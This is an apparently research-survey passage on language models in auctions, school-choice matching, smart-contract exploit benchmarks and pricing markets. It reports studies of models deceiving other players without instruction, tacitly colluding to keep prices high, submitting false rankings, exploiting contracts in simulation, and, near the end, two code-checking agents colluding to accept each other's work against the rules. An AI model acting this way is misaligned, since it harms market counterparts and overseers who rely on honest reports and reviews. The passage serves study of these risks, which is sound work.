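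In another test, Shah and colleagues kept the sealed-bid auction but told models to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-clock auction. Earlier research had found that people bid more honestly when given this description. It reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini was already close to honest and had little room to improve, which would explain a lack of improvement but not why its error almost doubled.

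The models also responded to closing rules much as people do. In simulated eBay-style auctions with a fixed closing time, the winning bid came in the last scheduled period 63 percent of the time. When the rules extended the auction after a late bid, this fell to 7 percent.

### Newer models

Zhu and colleagues left frontier reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 out of their main experiments because they wanted models that could understand the rules but still made enough mistakes to study. They predicted in May that frontier models would soon master these auctions. The errors of their four main models are therefore not evidence of what current models can do.

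The September revision includes sealed-bid auction tests of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard description of the rules, their bids differed from their true values by about 3 cents on average. The prompts that had helped the older models did not change this figure. More than half of GPT-5's plans contained a formal argument that honest bidding was optimal, compared with about 1 percent or less for each of the older models.

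Some of these models bid much less accurately when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules. Under the new wording, each bidder had a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else, and paid that price if she bid more. This is still a second-price auction, but Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value under the standard wording, now missed it by an average of $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction, which is bidding two-thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A designer who wants honest bids should test the exact wording that models will see.

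The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two Llama models under the same strategy-proof bidding rule. Llama 3.1 8B made an exactly honest winning bid in 1 of 30 trials, and Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30. Scout had looked less honest in an earlier run because the scoring program took the first number in its answer as the bid, when the actual bid came last.

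A format that helps weaker models can hinder stronger ones. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy at the start but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no usable bids.

GPT-5-mini also made larger errors when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win such an auction, and that estimate is usually too high, so a sensible bidder adjusts for this instead of simply bidding her own estimate. By Shah and colleagues' measure for these auctions, GPT-5-mini's error was 15 percent under the second-price rule and 30 percent under the first-price rule, compared with 18 and 48 percent for people.

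When bidders knew their own values, however, GPT-5-mini adapted its bids to the payment rule, having been told to maximise its expected profit. It bid its true value in second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, where bidding the true value earns no profit, it lowered its bids to within 0.1 percent of the equilibrium. Its honesty in second-price auctions is therefore no reason to expect honesty under rules that reward lying.

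## How language models behave where misreporting can pay

If a mechanism rewards misreporting, its designer needs to know whether a model tries to misreport, whether doing so gets it a better outcome, and whether it would misreport without being instructed to. A model may misreport often but rarely benefit, or it may misreport successfully but only when instructed to.

### The families who learned the Boston rule

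The Boston school rule provides a human baseline. It assigned more than 75,000 students between 1999 and 2005, and some of their parents studied it closely. The West Zone Parents Group had about 180 members, who met regularly before each admissions season. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) quote advice from the group's October 2003 minutes. Parents could make their first choice a school they liked that had seats to spare, or they could gamble on a popular school and put a less popular one second as a safe choice.

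Other families did not follow this advice. Nearly 20 percent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27 percent of those students got none of the schools on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that many unassigned students could have had a seat at one of their listed schools if they had ranked the same schools differently. Computation was not much of a barrier, since the group's strategy fits into two sentences, but these families had nobody to tell them about it.

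Pathak and Sönmez model a district with sincere students, who rank schools truthfully, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best ranking given what everyone else submits. In equilibrium, a sincere student keeps her priority at her first choice but falls behind every sophisticated student at all her other choices. In the equilibrium that is best for students, a sincere student who becomes sophisticated does at least as well as before, while the other sophisticated students do no better and may do worse. In the earlier three-student example, student 2 takes student 3's seat at B by learning to rank B first.

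An informed group therefore has a reason to keep its advice private and to defend the rule. At a public hearing in June 2005, the leader of the West Zone group said, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources".

The group loses its advantage if everyone becomes sophisticated. The equilibrium outcomes of the Boston rule are then the stable assignments, in which no student would rather attend a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance with honest rankings produces the stable assignment that is best for every student, so families who all strategize perfectly under the Boston rule can do no better than they would under deferred acceptance by ranking schools honestly. A language model that gave every parent the same good advice would move a district toward these outcomes.

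*A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) calculates the effect on first choices in a large market with random preferences. With n students and n schools of one seat each, a school fills in the first round if at least one student ranks it first. If everyone is honest, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

so about 63 percent of students get their favourite school. If everyone strategizes, the share falls to roughly 1/log n, which is about 14 percent for 1,000 students. The district might not notice this drop in its own records. Students can reach any of these equilibria by ranking first the school they will end up with, so all of them would appear to get their first choice.

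Students who report their true preferences do not always lose under the Boston rule. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, study large random markets with coarse priorities, where many students share the same priority at a school. They prove that many sincere students can prefer the Boston rule to deferred acceptance, and that many sophisticated students can prefer deferred acceptance. Who gains from a new source of expert advice therefore depends on the district's priorities as well as on who receives the advice.

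### Two rules that allow students to swap

Deferred acceptance can leave two students wanting each other's seats. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ana ranks them Y, X, Z; Ben ranks them X, Y, Z; and Cleo ranks them X, Z, Y. School X's priority order is Ana, Cleo, Ben; school Y's is Ben, Ana, Cleo.

Ana applies to school Y, while Ben and Cleo apply to school X. X tentatively accepts Cleo and rejects Ben, who applies to Y and displaces Ana. Ana then applies to X and displaces Cleo, who goes to Z. Because Cleo temporarily held the seat at X, Ana ends up at X and Ben at Y, although each prefers the other's school.

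Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, looks for students like Cleo. The version used in the experiment below has three steps:

1. Run deferred acceptance.
2. Find the last point at which a student held a seat, caused the school to reject somebody else, and later lost the seat herself. Delete that school from her list.
3. Run deferred acceptance again, and repeat until no such student remains.

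With X deleted from Cleo's list, Ben gets X and Ana gets Y in the first step. Cleo still goes to Z, so she is no worse off. But the assignment is no longer stable, because she wanted X and has higher priority there than Ben.

EADA is not strategy-proof. For some sets of preferences, a student who knows everyone's list can gain by misreporting. But a student who sees only the final result can never be certain that lying would have been better for her than telling the truth.

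Top trading cycles reaches the same assignment by letting students trade their priorities. Each student points to her favourite remaining school, and each school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, every student in the loop gets the school she points to and leaves. Here Ana points to Y, Y points to Ben, Ben points to X, and X points to Ana. The rule is strategy-proof because any trade open to a student stays open until she leaves, so she can safely try for her favourite first. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proposed both this rule and deferred acceptance to Boston as replacements.

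| Rule, with honest rankings | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | X (second choice) | Y (second choice) | Z (second choice) |
| EADA | Y (first) | X (first) | Z (second) |
| Top trading cycles | Y (first) | X (first) | Z (second) |
| Boston | Y (first) | Z (third) | X (first) |

Under the Boston rule, Ben could have got Y by ranking it first.

### Five applicants and five places

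Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under these four rules and under random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a random order. Each market had five applicants and five places. Each applicant's prompt contained its true ranking, an instruction to get a place as high as possible on that ranking, and an explanation of how the rule worked. It did not include the rule's name or whether honesty was the best strategy.

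Every applicant also saw everyone else's true ranking and all the priorities. Hoshino and colleagues chose this setting because it makes misreporting easiest and is therefore the hardest test of the rules. In a real school district, a family would have to guess most of this information.

They described the market as matching job seekers to companies, students to high schools, or parents to nursery schools, and used five sets of preferences. In one set, all the companies or schools had the same priority order. The other four had varied priorities and differed in whether deferred acceptance produced temporary seat-holders like Cleo and whether anybody could gain by lying under EADA. Each model played each combination 100 times, making 15,000 markets in total under the five rules.

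The table shows how often applicants submitted their true ranking.

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–72% and 87–96% in two experiments |
| EADA | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | no | lowest of the five rules | about 20% |

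The figures for people come from several experiments. Only the comparison for deferred acceptance and EADA is closely matched, because Hoshino and colleagues took the instructions and the relevant preferences from an experiment by Cerrone and colleagues. The models' figures for these two rules are averages over the two sets of preferences in which somebody could gain by lying under EADA. The figure for people under the Boston rule comes from a laboratory experiment cited by Pathak and Sönmez.

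People were more honest under EADA than under deferred acceptance, even though, of the two, lying can help only under EADA. The models were more honest under deferred acceptance, as the theory predicts. They also misreported often under the Boston rule, where the gains are easiest to see. But their behaviour did not fully match the theory. Gemini was generally less honest under top trading cycles, where lying cannot help, than under EADA, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

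The comparison between deferred acceptance and EADA may be flawed, because the paper's appendix prints the same rules for both, including the step that deletes schools from lists. This is probably a copying error, since the models behaved significantly differently under the two mechanisms. But if the models did read identical rules, the comparison shows nothing about how they respond to incentives.

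The 87 percent rate of honest rankings under EADA also doesn't show that the models passed up profitable lies. In one of the two sets of preferences, only one specific applicant can gain by lying, and only if the others are honest. If that applicant lied every time and the other four never did, 80 percent of the rankings would still be honest. To measure restraint, a designer has to count only the applicants who could have gained by lying.

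The description of the market also affected honesty, which was about four percentage points lower on average in the job market than in either school setting, although the rules and preferences were identical. GPT-5.2 accounted for much of this difference, misreporting more often as a job seeker under deferred acceptance, EADA and top trading cycles. A model that reports honestly in a test about nursery places may therefore be less honest in a labour market that uses the same rule.

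In their written reasoning, the models sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their rules so that models can learn the intended behaviour. This could help with a strategy-proof rule, but if the rule is manipulable, models would also learn how to exploit it from accurate documentation.

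### Misreports that worked and misreports that backfired

Hoshino and colleagues also examined whether misreporting had helped. For three of the five sets of preferences, they compared each applicant's place with the one it would have received if everybody had been honest. This analysis was exploratory and not preregistered.

Under the Boston rule, applicants that misreported usually ended up with a better place or the same one. Under EADA, few did better and many did worse, even when some misreport would have got them a better place. Hoshino and colleagues could not determine whether the models had misunderstood the rules or overthought their strategy.

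People did worse than the models under the Boston rule in an experiment by Featherstone and Niederle, which Hoshino and colleagues describe. Many participants misreported their preferences, but they did not find the best misreports even after repeated practice in simple markets. The models may have done better partly because they could see everyone's preferences.

The analysis does not isolate the effect of each lie, because it compares the actual market with one in which every applicant is honest. If Ana and Ben both misreport, Ana may get a better place only because of Ben's lie, and her own lie may even have left her worse off. Rerunning the market with Ana's true ranking and Ben's false one would show the effect of her lie. The reports in such an experiment are already recorded, so this calculation is easy to add.

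Unsuccessful lies also made the overall outcome worse. An assignment is efficient if no applicant can get a better place without another getting a worse one. Under two sets of preferences, deferred acceptance, EADA and top trading cycles would all have produced efficient assignments if every applicant had reported honestly. In practice, EADA and top trading cycles produced them less often than deferred acceptance, because more applicants misreported. Random serial dictatorship, the simplest of the five rules, produced efficient assignments at least 99 percent of the time.

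The EADA results are therefore mixed for a designer who relies on complexity. The models rarely found a profitable lie, but some submitted unprofitable ones. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting switched off, so the experiment may understate how well it can handle a complicated rule.

### Lowering a bid by the right amount

A first-price auction is an easier test to interpret, because bidders must bid below their value to profit and the only difficulty is deciding how far below.

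Older models lowered their bids too little. In Shah and colleagues' tests, 86 to 98 percent of the errors by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were bids above the equilibrium. Only about two-thirds of people's errors were in that direction.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30. Her two rivals' values are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $49, and both rivals bid two-thirds of their value, as in equilibrium. Her expected profit from a bid of b is

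(30 − b) × (1.5b / 49)²

The first factor is her profit if she wins, and the second is the chance that both rivals bid less than b. The equilibrium bid of $20 earns $3.75 on average. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o bid about 82 percent of its value under this rule. Here that would be a bid of $24.60, which would win more often than the equilibrium bid but earn $3.06 on average, about 18 percent less.

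The models that Shah and colleagues tested misreported readily but poorly. They also showed no meaningful learning in repeated auctions where bidders saw the results of earlier ones.

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at the equilibrium with the same instructions as the older models, so the difference in bidding came from skill. The models were all prompted to maximise profit, so none was acting on its own initiative.

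### Profitable flaws in deployed contracts

Matching markets and sealed-bid auctions test models that answer in text, while smart contracts offer evidence on models that can write and run code against real economic rules. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes smart contracts as programs at fixed addresses on a blockchain, which run exchanges, lending markets and other services that together hold billions of dollars. Like a mechanism, a contract maps what participants submit to payments. Somebody can often use a flaw in a contract to take other people's money immediately and irreversibly. In an example Anthropic gives, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer in November 2025 by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers.

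Researchers can measure a model's ability to find such flaws without harming anybody. They copy the blockchain as it stood before a real attack, let the model try to exploit the contract, and count the money it would have taken.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had found exploits worth a combined $4.6 million in such simulations. It counted only contracts that people had attacked after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the attacks. The models succeeded on 19 of these 34 contracts, according to CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits*.

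The models had less success with contracts that nobody was known to have attacked. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes a separate test on 2,849 new contracts, in which agents found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 earned $3,694 in simulated revenue and cost about $3,476 to run, a profit of $109 per exploit. Searching at random for flaws in new contracts was therefore only slightly profitable at 2025 prices, but lower running costs would raise the profit.

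*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger collection of real attacks from 2020 to 2026. In each of the exploitation task's 200 cases, the agent was told the flaw's location and type and had to exploit it for profit. The table shows the average share of the original attacker's profit that each model captured, with gains above the attacker's counted as 100 percent.

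| Model | Average share of the attacker's profit | Total simulated profit | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | $9.2 million | $0.34 |

The average share is a better guide to ability than the dollar total. Half of the attacks in the full collection earned $49,000 or less, but the largest earned $513 million, so one or two cases can decide which model makes the most money. GPT-5.5 earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4, although their average shares were almost the same. GPT-5.2, which Hoshino and colleagues used in their matching markets, did far worse than both.

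The best score for finding and classifying flaws without this help was 37.5 percent. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 repaired only 23.4 percent of the contracts, where a successful repair had to stop the attack without breaking legitimate uses. A designer who relies on a model to fix a contract's flaws should therefore not expect it to keep up with an attacker using the same model. The attacks in this collection were real and public, so models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the scores.

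Most of these exploits are not misreports such as a false bid or ranking. Many depend on coding errors, such as a missing check on who may use a function. The attacks most similar to ordinary manipulation distort a price the contract relies on, and price manipulation accounts for 23 percent of the cases in the full collection.

The experiments are still relevant to the computation and information barriers, because smart contracts remove most of both. The contracts' rules and balances are public, and the agents in Huang and colleagues' exploitation task could test an attack on a copy of the blockchain and see its profit before submitting it. If a school district published its assignment program and past rankings, families' agents could run similar tests.

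### Deception without instructions

Experiments that tell a model to earn money or find a flaw do not show what it would do by default. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested the default behavior of eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Opus and Llama 3 70B.

Each model played a short game with another player. The model privately chose A or B and sent the other player a message in its own words. The other player then chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it contradicted the model's actual choice. Nothing in the prompts suggested lying.

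Taylor and Bergen varied how useful a lie could be. In the main game, the players had opposing interests, so one could gain by misleading the other. In a cooperative game, both players did best by coordinating. In a third game, every outcome was worth zero. They also ran the main game with the other player choosing first, which made any lie useless, and with an added reminder that "lying is morally wrong". Each model played each version 144 times.

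| Version of the game | Deceptive messages, all eight models |
|---|---|
| Opposed interests | 19% |
| Opposed interests, other player has already chosen | 4% |
| Opposed interests, with the moral reminder | 9% |
| Cooperative | 15% |
| No stakes | 6% |

The drop from 19 to 4 percent is the clearest sign that the models deceived less when deception was less useful. Some contradictions must be mistakes, because they occurred even when nothing was at stake. The cooperative game is harder to explain, because the models contradicted themselves almost as often as in the main game even though they had little to gain by lying.

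The averages also hide large differences between models. In the main game, GPT-3.5 Turbo never deceived the other player, while GPT-4 Turbo did so in 16 percent of trials and Llama 3 70B in 49 percent.

Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning, as measured by a competition mathematics benchmark, tend to deceive more. The relationship is loose, since Claude Opus had the highest score of the models they compared but deceived less often than Claude Sonnet, whose score was a third lower. They had comparable scores for only seven models, which also differed in their training. The result is a reason to test newer models for this tendency, but it cannot predict their behaviour.

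A model that avoids false statements to another player might still submit a false ranking to a mechanism. People often see strategic voting or ranking as legitimate, and models learn from what people write. Hoshino and colleagues' prompts distinguished an applicant's "True Preference List" from the "Choice Ranking List" it submitted, which suggests to the model that the two may differ. Asking applicants to certify that their rankings match their true preferences might lead to more honest rankings.

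### Whether a user can instruct the honesty away

A designer might hope that models' honesty will remain a barrier even as their skill improves. Taylor and Bergen's one-sentence moral reminder offers some support, since it halved the overall rate of deception and cut GPT-4 Turbo's deceptive messages from 23 to none. Training can push models towards honesty much more thoroughly than a sentence in a prompt can. Most people also leave a model's default behaviour unchanged, and may never think to ask it to misreport.

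But the same result shows how much a model's honesty can depend on its instructions, and the participant in a mechanism usually writes those. Taylor and Bergen cite an earlier experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 to pretend to be human, and with the best prompt it fooled people 54 percent of the time. The participant doesn't have to mention lying, either. Shah and colleagues asked only for the highest expected profit, and GPT-5-mini lowered its bids to match the rule. The moral reminder also worked unevenly, with Llama 3 70B's deceptive messages falling only from 71 to 58.

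Even a model that refused every request to lie could not stop its user from misreporting. A parent could ask which ranking would give her child the best chance at school B, then fill in the form herself. Or she could falsely tell the model that B was her favourite, and it would submit a false ranking because it could not check her true preferences.

People also disagree about what a model should refuse. Boston's own school guide advised parents to rank strategically, so a model that withheld this advice would leave its users worse off than families who had read the guide. Developers are more likely to block help with stealing from a smart contract than help with ranking schools, so honesty training may offer the least protection where strategic reporting is legal and familiar.

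Default honesty can still reduce the number of people who manipulate a mechanism. How much this helps depends on how many manipulators it takes to do harm. In the earlier Borda election, the outsider won only because two large camps both buried their rivals, so honest defaults for most voters would have prevented that result. Under the Boston rule, families who asked for a strategy would still have the advantage that the West Zone parents had. A single attacker can exploit a flawed smart contract, so honest defaults for most users do little to protect it.

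## Collusion between agents and the use of several identities

Strategy-proofness rules out only manipulation by one participant acting alone. In the earlier painting auction, two colluding bidders could lower the price only to 4, the third bidder's value. They can save more when there is no third bidder. If two bidders value a painting at 10 and 9 in a second-price auction and the second agrees to bid 0, the price falls from 9 to 0. A side payment of 4 from the first to the second then leaves both better off at the seller's expense. Similarly, the two kitchen inspectors from the first section could agree to call every kitchen clean and collect their bonuses without looking.

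The second-price rule also makes this agreement easy to keep. As long as the first bidder bids her true value, the second can win only by overpaying. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to bid close to 0 to save as much, and her partner could then win the painting by bidding slightly more. So in this respect a strategy-proof auction can be easier to rig than a manipulable one. The bidders still have to find each other and share the gain, with a payment or by taking turns to win.

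### One bidder with two names

A bidder who can open a second account does not need a partner to collude. A false-name report is an extra report that one participant submits under another identity. Suppose a VCG auction offers two items, A and B. Bidder 1 offers 100 for the pair and nothing for either item alone, while bidder 2 values the pair at 80. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 80.

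Bidder 2 can instead bid 100 on A under one name and 100 on B under another. Together these bids beat bidder 1's offer by 200 to 100. VCG charges each name the loss it imposes on everyone else. Without the first name, the others could get at most 100, from either bidder 1 or the second name. With it, they still get 100, because the second name wins B. The first name therefore pays 100 − 100 = 0, and so does the second. Bidder 2 gets both items for nothing, although bidder 1 values them more.

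Bidding under false names can also lose money. If a third bidder offers 90 for A alone, the first name must pay 90, so bidder 2 spends 90 on a pair he values at 80. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) gives examples of both gains and losses. Like other manipulators, a false-name bidder needs to know something about the rival bids.

In 1999, Sakurai and colleagues pointed out the problem of bidders using several identities, according to *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*. Yokoo and colleagues, whose papers include *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, did much of the original work on false-name-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain from extra identities. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) reports their finding that bidders can profit from a second identity in any auction that always allocates items efficiently.

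A bidder gains nothing from using extra names under VCG if the value that the other bidders together place on an additional item never rises as they get more items. Bidder 1 violates this condition, because one item is worth nothing to her and the second adds 100. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, when such bidders may be present and under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value, which is two thirds for two items and one fifth for nine. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies a stronger attack, in which a bidder can also withdraw some of her false identities after seeing the result.

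Sellers can use the same trick. Suppose a contractor can do a job at a cost of 10 and the next cheapest option costs 30. VCG pays the contractor 30. If he poses as two firms that each do half the job for 5, neither half is any use without the other, so each firm receives 30 − 5 = 25 and the contractor collects 50.

Neither example takes much computation, though Sanghvi and Parkes proved that finding a profitable set of false names can be NP-hard. A software agent can easily submit bids from many accounts, so the main obstacle is whatever identity check the platform runs.

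### Two sellers who cannot talk

Separate owners have to coordinate, and they may manage it without any agreement. Tacit collusion is coordination that harms the other side of a market and arises without explicit agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the experiment that most later work on language models follows. Two sellers, each run by GPT-4, set prices at the same time in each of 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Seller i sells

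q_i = 100 · e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1)

units at a price of p_i, so a lower price attracts customers gradually instead of all at once. At the Nash price of 1.47, neither seller gains by changing her price alone. At the monopoly price of 1.93, their joint profit is as high as possible. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
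|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.65 | 1.93 | 41 | 19 |

Either seller can earn 41 instead of 34 by undercutting, so high prices are stable only if she expects to lose more later. Suppose one price cut would return both sellers to the Nash price for good, and a seller values profit in the next period at δ times the same profit now. She does best to keep her price high if

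δ ≥ (41 − 34) / (41 − 22)

or roughly 0.4.

Fish and colleagues told the models to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or retaliation or mentioning that the rival was a computer. The models were given past prices and their own sales and profits, and could pass written plans to their later selves. Prices rose above the Nash level under both prompts tested. The first prompt, which repeated that profit mattered most, brought profits close to the monopoly level. The second, which included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices than the first. A GPT-4 agent under the first prompt would also say, if asked, that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to more than what they knew.

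Fish and colleagues tested whether agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They rewound saved markets and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one. The next price rose by 0.039 on average. The experiment shows a causal effect, but a small one, and only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues also report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 and in first-price auctions.

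### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied this market one feature at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs locally. They ran ten markets per condition for up to 1,000 periods. Their prompts gave "patient" agents a δ of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a δ of 0.

Two patient agents settled at 1.80, 22 percent above the Nash price, while two myopic agents settled at the Nash price. A patient agent paired with a myopic one raised prices by only 10 percent. When both were patient but one could not see the other's past prices, prices rose by 7 percent. This fits the theory, since a seller who may not notice a price cut cannot reliably punish it. If she notices only half of her rival's price cuts, the δ the rival needs to sustain collusion rises from about 0.4 to more than 0.5.

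Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, and found prices 36 percent above their baseline with three sellers and 3 percent above it with five. Their baseline was always 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as sellers join. The last two columns of the table correct for this, using the same demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Nash price for that number | Rise over that price |
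|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Five sellers therefore kept the price slightly above the Nash level, although they never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods. The 1.51 is the average of the lowest final prices, so the typical price was higher. The peak at three sellers may be partly luck, because the monopoly price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, a round number that a model might choose anyway.

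Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, running five markets per condition. Two patient agents settled at a price of 2.31, which is 57 percent above the Nash price and well above the monopoly price. Each seller earns about 24 per period at that price, barely more than the 22 it would earn at the Nash price, so this is poor evidence of skilful collusion.

### Copies of one model and mixtures of several

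Sellers who run the same model might find it easier to guess what the others will do. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers, a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each combination and measured collusion as

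(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

over the last 50 periods, so that 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Markets that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
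| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets had the highest prices and the lowest index, because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

Copies of the same model had no general advantage in colluding. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the most collusive market was mixed. Markets with one seller of each model were much less collusive than the single-model average, but under Lee's main test even this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

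Copies of the same model, however, share habits. Every Gemini seller in every market opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. Four copies therefore start at the same high price without communicating, which solves one of the hardest problems in tacit collusion. But the shared price may not be good for the sellers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, they stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit, while describing a stable cooperative arrangement in their notes.

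In mixed markets, the sellers who kept the price up earned less than their competitors. Gemini sellers paired with DeepSeek sellers charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, took more of the customers and earned more. Keppo and colleagues also saw a leader and a follower emerge when they paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, and prices still rose by 21 percent. When they replaced one of the two language models with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns prices by trial and error, the rise fell to between 2 and 8 percent. Different language models may therefore be similar enough to coordinate with each other but not with other kinds of algorithm.

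Evidence from real markets is limited to older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not when only one did. That study doesn't show whether the two stations had to use the same program for margins to rise.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices are a sign of strategy only if undercutting them would bring a response. Sellers in Lee's markets usually didn't respond to being undercut. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next period 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time.

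Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether sellers punish a price cut. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut her price for a single period, and compare her rival's next moves with those in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers where possible, so any difference should come from the cut. A response counts as punishment only if it is larger than an ordinary competitive one, because even a seller who cares only about current profit would lower her price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each 1.00 that a rival cuts.

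Of the nine prompted pricing agents Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Fish and colleagues report a stronger result for the same model. One possible reason is that Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, at 100 to 150 periods instead of 300, and prices in two of them were still falling at period 100.

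Other agents seemed to follow habits. Multiplying every price and cost by ten should make no difference to a strategic seller, but under Tran and Yu's own prompt it changed the relative price level in six of seven cases. The models appear to have anchored on particular numbers.

Older evidence for punishment may also be weaker than it looked. Fish and colleagues had found that sellers lower their prices after a rival does. Tran and Yu reproduced this pattern after telling the open model gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish anyone. What agents write is also unreliable evidence, since several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

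Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit, and then had it compete against a copy of itself. The model learned to keep its price high when trained against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. In both cases, pairs of copies could settle on a price of twice the product's cost and earn about one and a half times the Nash profit. But only models trained against the undercutting rival punished price cuts enough to make them unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs. Even in those runs, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

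This experiment most closely resembles competing firms deploying the same trained model, and it shows that copies can end up enforcing high prices even though nobody trained them to collude. It also shows why one cannot tell from records of prices and profits whether sellers are colluding, since both kinds of pair produced nearly identical records. The remedy depends on which kind is present, because a competitor willing to undercut can profit if nobody punishes price cuts, whereas an enforced cartel would retaliate.

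### After the incentive or the partner changes

Once agents have started colluding, an operator might stop rewarding them or replace one of them. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies outside a market. Two agents checked code and then had to accept or reject each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the other's complete log, which was always too large for their message channel, but the reward favoured accepting. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both accepted anyway, and saved 15 such histories for each of three models to replay under different conditions.

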